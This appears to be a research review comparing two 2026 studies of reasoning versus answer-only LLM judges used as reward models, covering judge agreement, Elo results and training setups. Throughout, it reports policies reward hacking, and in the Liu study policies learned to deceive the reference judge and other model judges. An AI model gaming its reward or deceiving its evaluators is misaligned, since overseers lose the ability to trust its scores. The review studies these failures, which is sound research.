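Two studies from 2026 used a reference judge to compare policies trained with and without reasoning judges, and they reached opposite results. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, score answers to a wide range of instructions from 0 to 9. They then trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these scores. The judges without reasoning learned only to predict the score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning traces as well as its scores. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

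1 − (difference between the two scores)² / 81

so a judge that gave a 6 where the reference judge had given an 8 earned 0.95.

Training with any judge that didn't reason led to severe reward hacking. The policies eventually scored close to the maximum of 9 with most of these judges, while the reference judge's ratings rose and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak, much as in the earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point didn't prevent the fall.

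The reference judge's ratings of policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly. Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, still got worse by the reference judge's ratings, though less severely than those trained with judges that didn't reason.

The table shows how closely eight of the judges agreed with the reference judge on a fixed test (Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100) and what happened to the policies they trained.

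| Judge | Agreement | Reference judge's ratings of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after an early rise |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Fell after an early rise |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, 982 tokens on average | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better than with 43 tokens, worse than with 982 |
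| 8B, reasoning, 43 tokens | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |

Agreement was a poor predictor of how training turned out. The judge with the highest agreement did not reason but used criteria the reference judge had written for each instruction, and its policies ended in reward hacking. Three other judges had agreement of about 86. The policies trained with one got high ratings, those trained with another got middling ratings, and those trained with the third ended in reward hacking.

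Longer reasoning improved both agreement and the policies' ratings. Increasing its length from 43 to 200 tokens raised agreement by 6.1 points, and increasing it from 200 to 982 added another 3.4. But the three judges differed in more than length. One learned from traces that the reference judge wrote at low effort, one from medium-effort traces and one from high-effort traces, and the reference judge had labelled the data at high effort. The judge with the longest traces was therefore also the closest copy of the reference judge.

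When Liu and colleagues read the highly rated answers, they found that the policies had learned to deceive the reference judge and other model judges. The high ratings therefore show that a policy trained with a reasoning judge could satisfy the reference judge, while a policy trained without one could not, but they can't show that reasoning judges made the answers better.

The reasoning judges also used a lot of computing power. They ran on 32 graphics processors while the policy trained on another 32, and a full run took about 120 hours, or roughly 7,700 processor-hours. In a smaller experiment, 8B judges compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them. Training a policy this way took about six times as long and produced the same pattern. Reasoning alone wasn't enough, since an ordinary Qwen3-4B with reasoning on, but without training on the reference judge's data, improved the policies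 only slightly.

### Higher ratings with answer-only judges

Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges matched the reference judge's choices between short stories more often than non-reasoning judges did at every size. This advantage usually reversed when they used the judges to train other models. The reference judge, which gave only answers, picked the story with more Reddit votes in 79% of 1,000 pairs kept out of its training.

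They trained the policies with online DPO (direct preference optimisation). The policy writes two stories for the same prompt and the judge picks one. An update then makes the chosen story more likely and the other less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and training drops pairs whose two verdicts cancel out.

The reference judge compared stories from different points in training, and Raychev and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. A 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. The table compares answer-only and reasoning judges of the same size. It shows how many points higher the best rating was with the answer-only judge, and the win rate that this lead implies.

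| Policy | Judge | Lead of answer-only judge (95% interval) | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) | 85% |

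Policies trained with the answer-only judge were rated higher in seven of the eight settings, with an average lead of 126 points across all eight. The exception was the smallest policy, which peaked at 1,048 with the reasoning judge and 1,013 with the answer-only judge. Averaging each run's five best ratings gave the same seven wins and an average lead of 107 points.

These results are less certain than the intervals suggest, because the intervals account for chance in the recorded comparisons but not for variation from retraining the policies. Each setting had only one run per kind of judge, and four of the eight settings used the same two 4B judges.

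Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, losing an average of 130 points by the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. In a separate comparison with a 4B policy and a 4B reasoning judge, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the reference judge's rating fell from 803 to 501. This is a clear case of reward hacking.

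More training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful for training other models. A 4B reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge on 79.2% of the fixed pairs after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. This too is a single comparison, but both versions are the same judge, so a difference in format can't explain the result.

Raychev and colleagues suggest why fixed accuracy might mislead. For one pair of stories, let Δ measure how much more the policy favours the better story over the worse one than the frozen copy does. A correct verdict gives the loss −log σ(βΔ), and a wrong verdict gives −log σ(−βΔ), where β here is a setting of the training method. The gradients, which determine the direction and size of each update, differ by

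β∇Δ

and this quantity varies from pair to pair. Two judges with the same number of errors can therefore change the policy in different ways. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of pairs. If one judge's errors are random, many of their effects will cancel out. If the other's errors all favour stories with a surprise ending, the effects will add up. Raychev and colleagues offer the formula as a possible explanation and didn't measure these effects.

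It is also unclear whether training with answer-only judges produced better stories. In the setting with a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the stories from the answer-only policy's best point had the same opening line. In a follow-up, another judge, Qwen3-235B, compared the best-rated stories in two of the settings and preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5% (95% interval 41.7% to 63.1%).

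Raychev and colleagues call this follow-up inconclusive, and it leaves open which policy was better. But the leads in those two settings, 135 and 269 points, imply that the answer-only policies should have won about 75% of the comparisons, well above the top of the interval. Tournament ratings don't translate exactly into wins between two policies, and the reference judge's own ratings determined the best point of each run. Even so, the answer-only policies' advantage was probably smaller under the second judge than under the reference judge, if there was one at all.

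### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in so many ways that neither result refutes the other.

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Instructions of many kinds | Short stories |
| Judge's usual output | A score from 0 to 9 | A choice between two stories |
| Training of reasoning judges | Imitating the reference judge's traces, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning only |
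| Training of policies | GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of eight | Online DPO |
| Reference judge | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons | Qwen3-32B, which gives only a verdict |
| Judges whose policies got higher ratings | Reasoning | Answer-only |

The last two rows suggest an explanation, although neither study tested it. In each study, the more successful judges had the same format as the reference judge. A judge with the same format may share more of the reference judge's preferences, including on the unfamiliar answers that a policy writes late in training. Raychev and colleagues similarly suggest that trained judges may fall back on their original models' preferences when judging such answers, and that the answer-only judges may share these preferences with the answer-only reference judge.

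Having the same format can't be sufficient, though. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without the reference judge's traces, the judges still reasoned, but the policies trained with them ended up reward hacking. The 4B judge lost its advantage even though its agreement with the reference judge fell only from 85.9 to 85.1. In the follow-up on stories, Qwen3-235B also gave only a verdict, yet it didn't clearly prefer the answer-only policies.

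The evidence better fits the explanation that the successful judges had learned to imitate everything the reference judge wrote. gpt-oss-120b wrote a reasoning trace and a score, but the reference judge of stories gave only a verdict, so a reasoning judge had no trace to copy and had to develop its own way of reasoning. If so, the studies agree that reasoning judges that learn only from whether their verdicts are right can do well on a fixed test and still be poor judges to train a policy with.

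Other differences may matter too. A story offers fewer facts or steps to check than many instructions do, so reasoning may help less with stories. The length of training may also have contributed. In the study by Liu and colleagues, ratings rose fastest after 700 to 1,000 steps, whereas the main runs on stories lasted about 460, although the steps aren't the same size. The difference between scoring and choosing is a less likely cause, because reasoning judges still did better when Liu and colleagues had them choose between answers.

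Researchers could test this explanation by using two reference judges, one that reasons and one that doesn't, and keeping the stories, judge sizes and policy training the same. Each reference judge would supply the labels, and any reasoning traces, used to train its own set of judges. If imitating the reference judge is what matters, reasoning judges should train the better-rated policies when the reference judge reasons, and answer-only judges should do so when it doesn't. People would also have to rate the finished stories, which neither study had them do, because a policy can satisfy a reference judge without writing better stories.
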